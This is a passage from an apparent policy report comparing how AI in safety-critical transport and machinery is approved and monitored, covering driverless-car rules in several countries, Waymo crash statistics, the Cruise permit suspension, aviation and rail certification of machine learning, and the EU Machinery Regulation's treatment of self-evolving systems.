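The American figures lend the second side some support. An established device regulator has cleared hundreds of products whose public documents contain no results by sex or age, so device law alone doesn't guarantee that people outside the agency can see such gaps. The AI Act would only partly fix this, because the notified body would see the evidence on training data but the public mostly wouldn't. The complaint about duplication is also partly justified, but the Commission can already use its power under the Digital Omnibus to limit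 overlapping duties and leave the rest of the AI Act in place for devices.

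## Road transport: approvals and crash records

Software that finds tumours on scans generally needs an outside check before sale in both the EU and the United States. In the EU, an authority also has to approve driving software before the car goes on sale, but the software doesn't normally need such approval from the US federal government. Both approaches to driving software grew out of rules for ordinary cars.

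### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

The European Union (2024) applies type approval to systems and components as well as to whole vehicles. American makers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, investigates suspected defects and can require a recall. Its investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

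The American standards cover parts such as brakes, mirrors and airbags, but not how well software drives. Most driverless taxis still have a steering wheel and pedals, so they comply with rules written for human drivers, and their makers need no federal permission to let software do the driving. The first performance standards for automated vehicles are still some way off. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million project to speed them up (*Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*).

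A company needs permission to leave out driver controls. On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox, whose robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, a two-year exemption for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, trained remote assistants must be available at all times, the vehicles may not run in adverse weather, and Zoox must report every month on events such as lane departures. NHTSA can revoke the exemption or order every vehicle to stop.

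Federal officials therefore check a robotaxi without a steering wheel more closely than a driverless one that has a steering wheel, although both are equally dangerous to pedestrians. This is strong evidence that who needs an outside check depends more on existing approval systems than on danger. Danger did influence the conditions then placed on Zoox, which mostly concern how the vehicle drives.

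States add their own rules. Arizona allows full operation with the same insurance as any other car, while California requires approval and at least $5 million of insurance, according to a comparison by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026). A company could therefore carry passengers in Arizona before any authority had judged how well its software drives.

### What a driving system has to prove

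On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully driverless systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for countries with other systems, including the United States.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) put entry into force roughly a month later, which can't be right for Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the regulation on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

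Suppose a company wants approval for a driverless shuttle between a railway station and a hospital. Under the UN rules, it would need:

- A safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. One claim might be that the shuttle can stop for someone who steps out from behind a parked van.
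- An audited safety management system covering the shuttle's whole life. It should settle, for example, who can take every shuttle off the road at two in the morning.
- Results from simulations, test tracks and real roads, with evidence that the simulations are credible. The company might show that its simulator correctly predicts the stopping distances it measures on the track.
- Monitoring and reporting once the shuttle is in service, and a recorder that stores safety data for investigators.

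A driverless shuttle must drive at least as safely as a competent human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). That standard leaves a lot to judgement. At 30 km/h, a shuttle that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in about 7 metres, but standing passengers may fall. Braking at 2 metres per second squared is gentler but takes about 17 metres, which may be too far if someone steps out from behind a van. The safety case has to explain how the software chooses how hard to brake, or why the shuttle drives slowly enough for gentle braking to be sufficient.

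Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and reporting in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The complaint about paperwork that Nessler and his co-authors made against the draft AI Act could be made here too. But a fixed list of tests would be incomplete, because nobody can list everything that happens on a road. In May the experts drafting the rules considered whether to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

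The EU has had similar requirements for fully automated vehicles since 2022, two years before the AI Act. Manufacturers must document that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant traffic scenarios, and the EU sets criteria for judging their safety concept and simulation results. So driving software already needs an outside assessment, even though the AI Act leaves cars to vehicle law.

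### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 regulates the vehicle separately from the company that runs it. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* lists type approval, authorisation of the vehicle as self-driving, a licence for the operator of a vehicle with no human in charge, and continuing checks once the vehicle is on the road. A vehicle must be as safe as a "careful and competent" driver, which is stricter, at least in wording, than the UN's standard of a "competent" driver. The law firm CMS reports that the government consulted on ten draft safety principles until September 2026 and expects the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

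Permits for driverless passenger services became available earlier, on 15 May 2026. The government grants them, but in London it needs the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority. By early September nobody had used the permit scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the city's first robotaxis, Wayve cars on Uber's app, run under ordinary private hire licences and must have a human on board.

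A local authority can also refuse a service for reasons other than crashes, such as its effect on traffic, which medical device regulators don't usually have to consider. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) calls for TfL to consider congestion, delays to buses and access for disabled people. The vehicles on trial can't take wheelchairs, and without a driver, nobody would be there to help an older passenger get in.

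China published its first mandatory standard for automated driving on 30 July 2026. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human within their operational design domain. Authorities will review each company's ability to manage safety and audit its safety file, and a third party will run confirmatory tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

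Chinese cities regulate the services. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since October 2026, normally require one remote safety officer per vehicle, or one for every three vehicles with special approval. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company must send staff within 15 minutes. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) also lists Yantai's local rules for low-speed shuttles. It describes a draft national law under which a qualified testing institution would check that each system obeys traffic rules.

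| Place | Before the vehicle goes on sale | Before a driverless service starts | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | An authority approves the design, including the driving system | Permission under national traffic law | EU rules since 2022; UN regulation due in January 2027 |
| Britain | Type approval, then authorisation as self-driving | Operator licence; a passenger permit in the meantime | Permits since May 2026; the rest expected from late 2027 |
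| China | Company review, audit of the safety file, third-party tests and type approval | City permits | New types from July 2027, all types from July 2028 |
| United States | The maker certifies its own vehicle, or seeks an exemption | Depends on the state | No federal standard for driving software yet |

Driverless buses mostly come under the same approval systems as cars. China's new standard covers cars, buses and trucks, according to USITO's *SAMR & SAC Released Mandatory National Standard Intelligent and Connected Vehicle*. In the United States, a draft bill would require a safety case for automated commercial vehicles, but Baker Donelson's lawyers say the efforts in Congress have stalled. Federal safety rules for commercial vehicles cover both trucks and buses. The forecast of early certification is therefore right for public transport in the strict sense in the EU and China, and Britain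 is moving in that direction. In the United States, driverless buses could run on some roads without any outside approval of their software.

### How often driverless taxis crash

Most of the fleet evidence comes from one company, Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer causing any injury (841 fewer). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had 3 serious crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers, and about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026.

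In July 2026, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still large difference. Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

Insurance claims are another measure, and they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

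| Comparison | Miles | Outcome | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Waymo | 271 million | Any injury | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| IIHS | About 50 million | All crashes in the study | 68% | 60% to 76% |
| Insurance claims, against the newest cars | 25.3 million | Bodily injury claims | 90% | Statistically significant |

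The intervals for Waymo and IIHS come from a simple calculation that assumes crashes are independent and the human crash rate is known exactly. Under those assumptions, chance can't explain the difference. But the human rate isn't known exactly, and most objections to these studies are about that rate.

Companies that run driverless cars must report crashes to NHTSA under a special order, whereas human drivers often leave a minor crash without calling the police. Researchers correct for this by raising the human rate. For example, if police record two injury crashes per million miles and researchers raise the figure to three, an 82% reduction means 0.54 crashes per million miles for robotaxis. Even if the correction were entirely wrong and the true human rate were two, the reduction would still be 73%. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects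 that driverless crash data are much harder to sort through than human drivers' data. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but only a very large error would reverse the result.

The size of the reduction also depends on which human drivers Waymo is compared with. The average driver's crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, exhausted or texting, while the UN and British rules set the standard as a driver who is at least competent. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64%. So the fleet may well meet the legal standard, but these studies didn't test for that.

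Where the cars drive is a more serious problem. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that they drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo compares its crash rates with human rates on surface streets, which excludes motorways. Results also vary among Waymo's cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception. The London committee wasn't convinced that a safety record from American cities would apply to London's complex road network.

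*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars, which requires no mileage data. If software is especially good at avoiding crashes at junctions, those crashes should make up a smaller share of its total. The results are consistent with an earlier study of 56.7 million Waymo miles, in which collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most. This method can't show whether driverless cars crash less often overall, because a fleet could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

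Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on the streets where they operate. They are of little help to an authority deciding whether to approve another company's software, or a bus carrying standing passengers without seat belts.

### Why test miles cannot settle the risk of death

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out in 2016 how far a driverless fleet would have to travel to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They used a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the general formula for failure-free testing gives the distance:

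ln(20) / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles without a death

The result depends on which year's death rate is used. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at around 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At a rate of 1.4, the fleet would need only about 214 million miles.

Waymo's 271 million miles are now in that range, but they include a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles stopped at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes that a particular driver did nothing to cause, so leaving this one out would favour the software. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

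Requiring a death-free record would also often exclude good systems. Software with a death rate 80% below the human one would average about 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles, which gives it a 45% chance of at least one death and therefore of rejection. Passing would show only that the software was probably no worse than human drivers. To show a death rate 80% lower, the fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death.

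A software update can also restart the mileage count. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, its fleet would take around 16 months to cover 275 million miles, and the company would have to keep the software unchanged throughout, even if it found faults.

No authority could demand this evidence before the first sale, because a city with 100 driverless buses, each covering 40,000 miles a year, would need about 69 years to collect it. This delay is the best argument for the UN approach, in which the authority judges a safety case first and then monitors the vehicles in service. Injury crashes provide evidence much sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to deaths, because the rare situations that kill people may differ from those that usually injure them. The first passengers and the people around them inevitably bear some of the risk while the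 evidence is collected.

### The loss of Cruise's permit

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but hit her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

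A car should usually pull over after a collision, because stopping in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise's software did so without recognising that a person was under the car. A test with a dummy under the car would have been inexpensive, but someone had to anticipate the situation first. California had also missed this fault when it approved Cruise's service through its permit system.

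The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said the vehicles were unsafe for public operation and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. The accusation was based partly on the department's account that Cruise had at first not shown officials the footage of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide within days and recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a collision. General Motors has since abandoned its robotaxi plans, Automotive Dive reports.

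California stopped the service in 22 days, whereas a typical federal investigation takes 4 to 18 months. Officials in a state like Arizona, which doesn't require this kind of approval, would have had no permit to suspend. The case is therefore better evidence for operating licences that an authority can withdraw than for checks before sale.

The federal government didn't respond by requiring approval of driving software, but some of its newer measures would help in a similar case. Zoox must hand over crash data and video within set periods, and NHTSA's planned guidance covers how a vehicle should behave after a crash. The guidance won't be binding, and the conditions on Zoox apply only because its vehicles have no steering wheel, so they wouldn't have covered Cruise's car, which had one.

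## Aircraft and trains: draft rules and engineering trials

Aviation authorities approve an aircraft's design, manufacturer, operator and pilots. Commercial aircraft contained no AI components in 2024, not even in their entertainment systems, according to *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024). By then the FDA had listed more than 900 AI medical devices. Railways have been almost as cautious as airlines. Strict certification has so far mostly kept machine learning out of critical functions in both industries, so there are few approved products to study, and the evidence comes from draft rules and engineering trials.

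### Assurance levels

Aircraft engineers start by listing the ways each function could fail and rating each failure from harmless to catastrophic. Based on these ratings, they give the equipment a development assurance level from E to A. The higher the level, the more evidence the developer has to produce.

Luettig and colleagues built an experimental system called ADIMA, which uses neural networks to recognise devices connected to an aircraft's electronics, such as LED lights. Its possible failures cover the whole scale. The last column shows where the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in 2024 that it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples.

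| Level | Effect of failure | Example from ADIMA | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | It mistakes another device for a light and powers it, which could start a fire | Not yet accepted |
| B | Hazardous | It detects no lights at all, so the emergency lighting stays off | Not yet accepted |
| C | Major | It reports a broken light as working | Eligible |
| D | Minor | It reports a working light as broken, which leads to early maintenance | Eligible |
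| E | None | It gets the colour of a cabin light wrong | Eligible |

The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, uses the same five levels. It sets objectives for developers and describes activities and documents that can meet them (*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, 2022). For critical software, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement, so that no line is there without a reason.

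*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) identifies tracing requirements to code as a gap in the certification process for machine learning. No line of a neural network's code corresponds to a requirement such as recognising a runway. Code coverage, which testers of ordinary software use to check that their tests have run every line, is no more helpful. A single photograph may run every line of a neural network, because the code mostly repeats the same few calculations.

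The usual safety assessment concentrates on functions that fail. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that the assessment's methods can't deal well with human behaviour or with systems that keep affecting one another. For example, an air traffic controller who comes to trust the software's suggestions may stop noticing the bad ones, even though nothing has broken.

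### EASA's draft rules

The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law, so the detailed EU requirements have to come through EASA's rules. EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much authority it has:

- Level 0 analyses information without dealing directly with a user or feeding into a decision.
- Level 1 helps a person who makes the decisions.
- Level 2 can decide and act, but a person oversees it and can override it.
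- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

Software that reads the signs beside a runway would be at level 1 if it showed them to the pilot, and at level 2 if it steered the taxiing aircraft while the pilot watched. It would be at level 3 if nobody were on board. These levels are separate from the assurance levels and don't measure danger. A level 1 system can still be safety-critical, for example if it shows a pilot where the runway is in thick fog.

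EASA wants what it calls learning assurance in place of line-by-line tracing. The developer has to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on data that wasn't used in training. For the sign reader, the developer would first define the operational design domain, including the airports, weather and light in which the software has to work. It would then collect photographs that represent those conditions, check their labels, train the network and test it on new photographs. It would test the network again after installing it on the aircraft's computer, because converting it to run there can change the results.

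Proving that the data have no gaps may be the hardest part. EASA suggests dividing the operational design domain into small boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026). Three conditions with ten intervals each make 1,000 boxes, but ten such conditions make 10 billion. Many boxes are impossible, such as heavy snow at 35°C, but someone has to identify them.

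Experts often can't define an AI system's operating domain in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, note that some relationships, such as those that depend on the weather, are almost impossible to specify beforehand. They propose deriving the domain from recorded data instead. A kind of fog missing from the data would probably fall outside the domain. That is safe only if the system recognises the fog as unfamiliar and a pilot or another system can take over.

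EASA began turning its guidance into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published the proposal NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA promised a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

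As of 10 September 2026, EASA had not yet issued the second proposal, according to Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Consultation on the first had closed in March, but EASA had not published its responses to the comments. A company developing cockpit software can therefore see what kind of evidence EASA wants, but not the final rules for its own product.

In June 2026, EASA (2026) also published the proposed third issue of its concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. It extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. EASA can refer to the concept paper when setting conditions for a particular project, although the paper isn't law.

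### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to gain experience with applicants before it writes guidelines. It supports a framework called Overarching Properties, which Luettig and colleagues describe. A developer may propose its own way of demonstrating compliance, as long as it argues for three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what the users actually need.
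- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything else the system does has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is especially hard to show for a learned model. A model that reads signs may have learned to react to a yellow advertising board, but no document lists that behaviour, and the developer may never think to test for it.

The American approach gives developers more freedom, but the authority has to judge each new argument individually. Under EASA's approach, developers know earlier what they must prove. The difference may be smaller in practice, because Luettig and colleagues find that EASA's paper lacks detailed guidance on how to meet its objectives.

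Working groups at SAE, an engineering society based in the US, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are drafting a joint standard, ARP6983, that could fill that gap in the US and Europe. It initially covers models trained on labelled examples for less critical uses, and these models must finish learning before they go into service. The draft was open for consultation in 2025, according to *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026). Even when it is final, the standard won't settle what evidence the most critical systems need.

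### What engineers have tried

EASA's research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical ways to check whether a model works on new data, whether its data are complete and representative, and whether small disturbances change its output. EASA said in its 2024 concept paper that it would use the results to complete its list of acceptable methods. MLEAP therefore seems more an attempt to develop tests for certifiers than a trial certification of a product.

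*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes an attempt to take a system that finds and reads airport signs in camera images through the assurance process. Its developers had already shown that a simple version met the objectives for level D. They then upgraded it to level C by adding checks on the data and the learning process and by using two different neural networks for the same job. A disagreement between the networks signals that at least one of them is wrong.

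That is evidence that a developer can satisfy level C objectives for a real image-recognition task. But if an aircraft used the signs to steer itself and avoid entering an occupied runway, the same software would need level B or A, depending on the type of aircraft. Two networks with similar training data may also make the same mistakes.

Luettig and colleagues tried both the European and the American approach on ADIMA, a system that recognises LEDs by measuring how voltage changes with current and comparing the result with laboratory measurements of known lights. Its development followed EASA's process and met key objectives, but many other objectives didn't apply because EASA had written them for systems that work with people. Applying the American framework exposed several weaknesses in the argument for the neural networks. The trial therefore tested the draft guidance as much as the product,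 but on a much simpler task than recognising a runway.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) addresses a far more critical task, preventing mid-air collisions. ACAS X, a new collision-avoidance system, uses a table that scores every possible instruction in every situation. The full table is hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can imitate the table in much less space, but a mistake could turn an aircraft towards the one it is trying to avoid.

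A "safety net" corrects those mistakes in advance. Engineers compare the network's output with every entry in the original table and store the correct answer wherever the network is wrong. In flight, the computer checks this list first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. If the original table had a million entries and the network matched 97% of them, the list would need 30,000 corrections.

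The researchers tested many network designs on simplified systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. The best designs had three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 nodes and matched at least 97% of the table. Together with the corrections, they reproduced every answer in the original tables, while taking up almost 1,000 times less space than the horizontal table and over ten times less than the vertical one.

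This is a strong result, but it directly covers only the points in the table, and real aircraft will usually be somewhere between them. An earlier study checked whole regions between points, but it fixed the aircraft's speeds and considered only one value for the time until their closest approach. The tables in the 2026 study were also up to 10,000 times smaller than those for the full system.

The method also requires a complete set of correct answers in advance. Nobody has a table with the correct answer for every possible photograph of a runway, so a safety net can't work this way for a camera system. Even a perfect copy of the collision table would repeat any bad advice in the original.

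### Why levels A and B remain closed

EASA said in 2024 that it would not yet accept machine learning at levels A and B because there was too little operating experience and some of the hardest objectives still had no accepted method of proof. It said it would reconsider as experience grew. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues report that engineers have so far shown machine learning to be compatible with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected applications.

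Mathematical proof can help with small networks. One tool proved ten safety properties of early collision-avoidance networks, but its computing time grows exponentially with network size. A later comparison of such tools found none that was both complete and practical for large networks.

Aircraft engineers can sometimes build a critical function from independent parts that each have a lower assurance level, but EASA doesn't allow this reduction inside the AI part of a system. It does suggest putting a conventional monitor outside the AI part, with a conventional backup that takes over when the AI's output looks wrong. In an automatic taxiing system, for example, the monitor could be ordinary software that stops the aircraft at the edge of a runway unless it has clearance to cross, so much of the safety would come from the monitor.

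Experience at level C will provide only limited evidence for approving more critical functions. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year with a machine-learning function. About five weeks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that failures occur less than once in 100,000 hours, the usual limit for a major failure. It would take ten years without a failure to show the same for the usual limit for a hazardous failure, one in 10 million hours, and 1,000 years for a catastrophic failure.

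These engineering trials could not reveal kinds of failure that nobody had expected, as service experience could, or measure how often the systems would fail with real crews, dirty cameras and worn equipment. A developer could safely collect some of that evidence by running a level B function on ordinary flights without letting it act, and recording what it would have done.

### Driverless trains without machine learning

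In the EU, a new type of train needs authorisation from the EU Agency for Railways, or from a national authority if it will run in only one country and the applicant prefers that. Notified bodies check the design against EU technical specifications, and an independent assessor reviews how the company has handled significant risks. The manufacturer can then declare that later trains match the authorised type. National or local authorities approve metros and trams, which are outside this procedure. The AI Act's instruction to write its requirements into EU rail law therefore doesn't seem to apply to AI systems on metros.

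*Certifying AI in Safety-Critical Systems* (Lauthier, 2026) reports that driverless metros and similar systems already carry 25 million passengers a day. They don't need machine learning because one operator controls the tracks and the trains, the trains perform alike, and barriers keep people off the line. Conventional software prevents two trains from getting conflicting routes and applies the brakes if a train goes too fast.

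Railway engineers rate safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. On the Copenhagen Metro, route and speed control are at SIL 4, which allows at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, while the doors are at SIL 3. Authorities have approved driverless public transport for decades, so those approvals shouldn't count as confirming the forecast that AI in public transport will need certification.

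A main line is much harder to automate because it has level crossings, trains from different operators, and long stretches that people and animals can reach. At 100 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs nearly 390 metres to stop, so a driverless train would have to recognise a person on the track from at least that far away. Developers want to use AI for this, with cameras, radar and laser scanners.

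Lauthier considers AI exceptionally difficult to certify at SIL 3 or 4 without extensive additional controls. One of his solutions is to let AI advise on acceleration and braking while a conventional SIL 4 system enforces the speed limit. This works well for saving energy or keeping to the timetable, but not for obstacle detection, because the conventional system tracks other trains but doesn't detect obstacles such as a fallen tree.

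He also suggests two separate detection systems with different hardware, models and training data. The component that decides between them when they disagree then becomes safety-critical too. If it stops the train whenever either system detects an obstacle, fewer people will go undetected, but the train will also brake for more shadows and plastic bags.

### Missing railway standards

Railways use AI only for functions that aren't safety-critical, according to Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train manufacturer Alstom, in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They write that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy, far short of what the safety levels require.

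There is a gap, but the two figures measure different things. Accuracy is a share of cases, while a SIL limits dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours and its detector misses one obstacle in 100. It would then miss an obstacle about once in a million hours, which is within SIL 1. To reach SIL 4, it would have to miss no more than one obstacle in 10,000. To support that, a trial would need about 30,000 independent obstacles without a miss, which would take more than eight years at ten obstacles a day. The assessor would also have to accept the estimate of how rarely obstacles occur.

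There is still far too little public evidence from AI obstacle-detection trials to judge whether any system comes close. Lauthier describes the technology and where it would fit into a train, but gives no detection rates.

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also argue that existing laws and standards don't give clear guidelines for safety-critical AI on railways. An international technical report from 2024 offers interim advice on AI and functional safety, and a more detailed document is in preparation. A German specification from 2025 explains how to define an operational design domain for rail. Lauthier is somewhat more positive, saying that the European standard for railway software, EN 50716, has evolved to address machine learning. Both may be right, since a standard can address machine learning without setting a limit on how many obstacles a detector may miss.

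Alstom would benefit from clearer rules, because it could design products with less risk of refusal. But its engineers' complaint is consistent with EASA's admission that aviation lacks some methods of proof. For safety-related projects that need trustworthy explanations, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues currently recommend models simple enough for an auditor to understand completely, such as small decision trees. Such models may be suitable for diagnosing a faulty set of points, but they are unlikely to recognise a child on the track 390 metres away.

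## Industrial automation: machinery law and accident evidence

A robot arm can usually stop within half a second, and a stopped arm rarely hurts anyone. A train needs hundreds of metres to stop, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. Factory engineers can therefore let learned software steer a machine and rely on a simpler device to protect people by stopping it. Whether the AI needs an outside assessment depends largely on whether engineers rely on it to protect people.

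### Protecting people and raising output

Most automated machines have two layers of control. A programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer, reads the sensors and commands the motors many times a second. A separate safety controller monitors the emergency stops, gate switches and laser scanners, and can stop the machine whatever the first controller commands.

Machine learning is used mostly in the first layer, to raise output. It helps a robot arm grip jumbled parts in a bin, adapts the arm's path to each part, and rejects scratched products. In the safety layer, a learned system might recognise people in camera images and stop the robot when someone comes too close. Such systems still seem unusual. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), a representative of the European standards bodies thought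 that few machines used AI-based safety systems.

In mobile robots, safety functions can be hard to separate from functions that only raise output. One neural network may use the same camera image to find a quicker route around a pallet and to avoid hitting a worker. Engineers can separate the two functions by fitting a laser scanner that stops the robot when something is too close, regardless of the network's commands.

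### What the machinery regulation requires

The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the rules on autonomous robots and self-evolving systems among the regulation's central features.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. A correction moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. In CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers asked for the cybersecurity requirements to start later, but the Commission said in April that it foresaw no delay. In August, after the Digital Omnibus had become law, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks, still gave the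 date as 20 January.

Annex I of the regulation lists products that need special attention. Makers of the six categories in Part A must use a notified body. Four of the six are traditional hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-powered nail guns. The other two concern AI:

- Item 5 covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. It applies to components that makers sell separately.
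- Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in. The notified body assesses only that system, as the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026) confirm, so the maker still assesses the arm and the gripper alone.

Part B of Annex I has 19 categories, including circular saws, metal presses and devices that detect people. A maker can assess these products itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. Otherwise, it needs a notified body. Makers always assess machines outside Annex I themselves.

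Industrial robots are in neither part, so the maker can assess its own robot arm, even one strong enough to kill someone. Learned software that plans the arm's movements doesn't require a notified body either, even if an error could swing the arm into a worker, because its function is to move the arm, not to protect people. The AI Act's amended definition of a safety component is broader, but it doesn't change this, because AI in a product is high-risk only if product law also requires an outside assessment.

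| AI function | Purpose | If it fails | Assessor from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera system, sold separately, that stops a robot when a person approaches | Protection | The robot may hit someone | Notified body if the system counts as self-evolving; otherwise the Part B rules |
| The same system built into a robot | Protection | The robot may hit someone | Notified body if the system counts as self-evolving; otherwise the maker |
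| Software that plans an arm's path | Output | The arm may move unexpectedly, and a separate safeguard has to stop it | The maker |
| Route planning for a mobile robot | Output | The robot arrives late or its scanner stops it | The maker |
| Camera that rejects scratched parts | Output | Scrap and complaints | The maker |

### Does a frozen model evolve?

Developers often train a network, freeze its parameters and install the same copy in every machine. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", and the people who must apply it disagree about whether a frozen model qualifies.

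CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, told the European Commission's expert group in April 2025 that the term covers only AI that continues to learn after it enters service. It argued that otherwise even the most basic deterministic AI with a safety function would need assessment by a notified body. The Commission replied that the test is whether the machine's reaction is predictable.

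That test doesn't settle whether frozen models count. A frozen network always gives the same answer for the same image, but nobody can predict how it will respond to a worker in an unfamiliar reflective jacket. Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models do count, because the evolution took place during training and shows in operation. Intertek is a certification company and would earn fees from this reading.

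The regulation's preamble exempts software that can neither learn nor evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A neural network frozen after training can no longer learn, but nobody programmed the rule by which it recognises a person. In *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a presentation for the German machine builders' association VDMA, Gorenflos López (2025) points out that there can be many gradations between exempt software and a system that keeps learning.

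Another passage supports CEMA, because it requires makers to assess foreseeable hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour over its life, and a frozen model's behaviour does not evolve. The wording therefore seems to favour the narrow reading, but the rule's purpose favours the broad one, since a frozen network can fail to detect a worker just as a learning one can.

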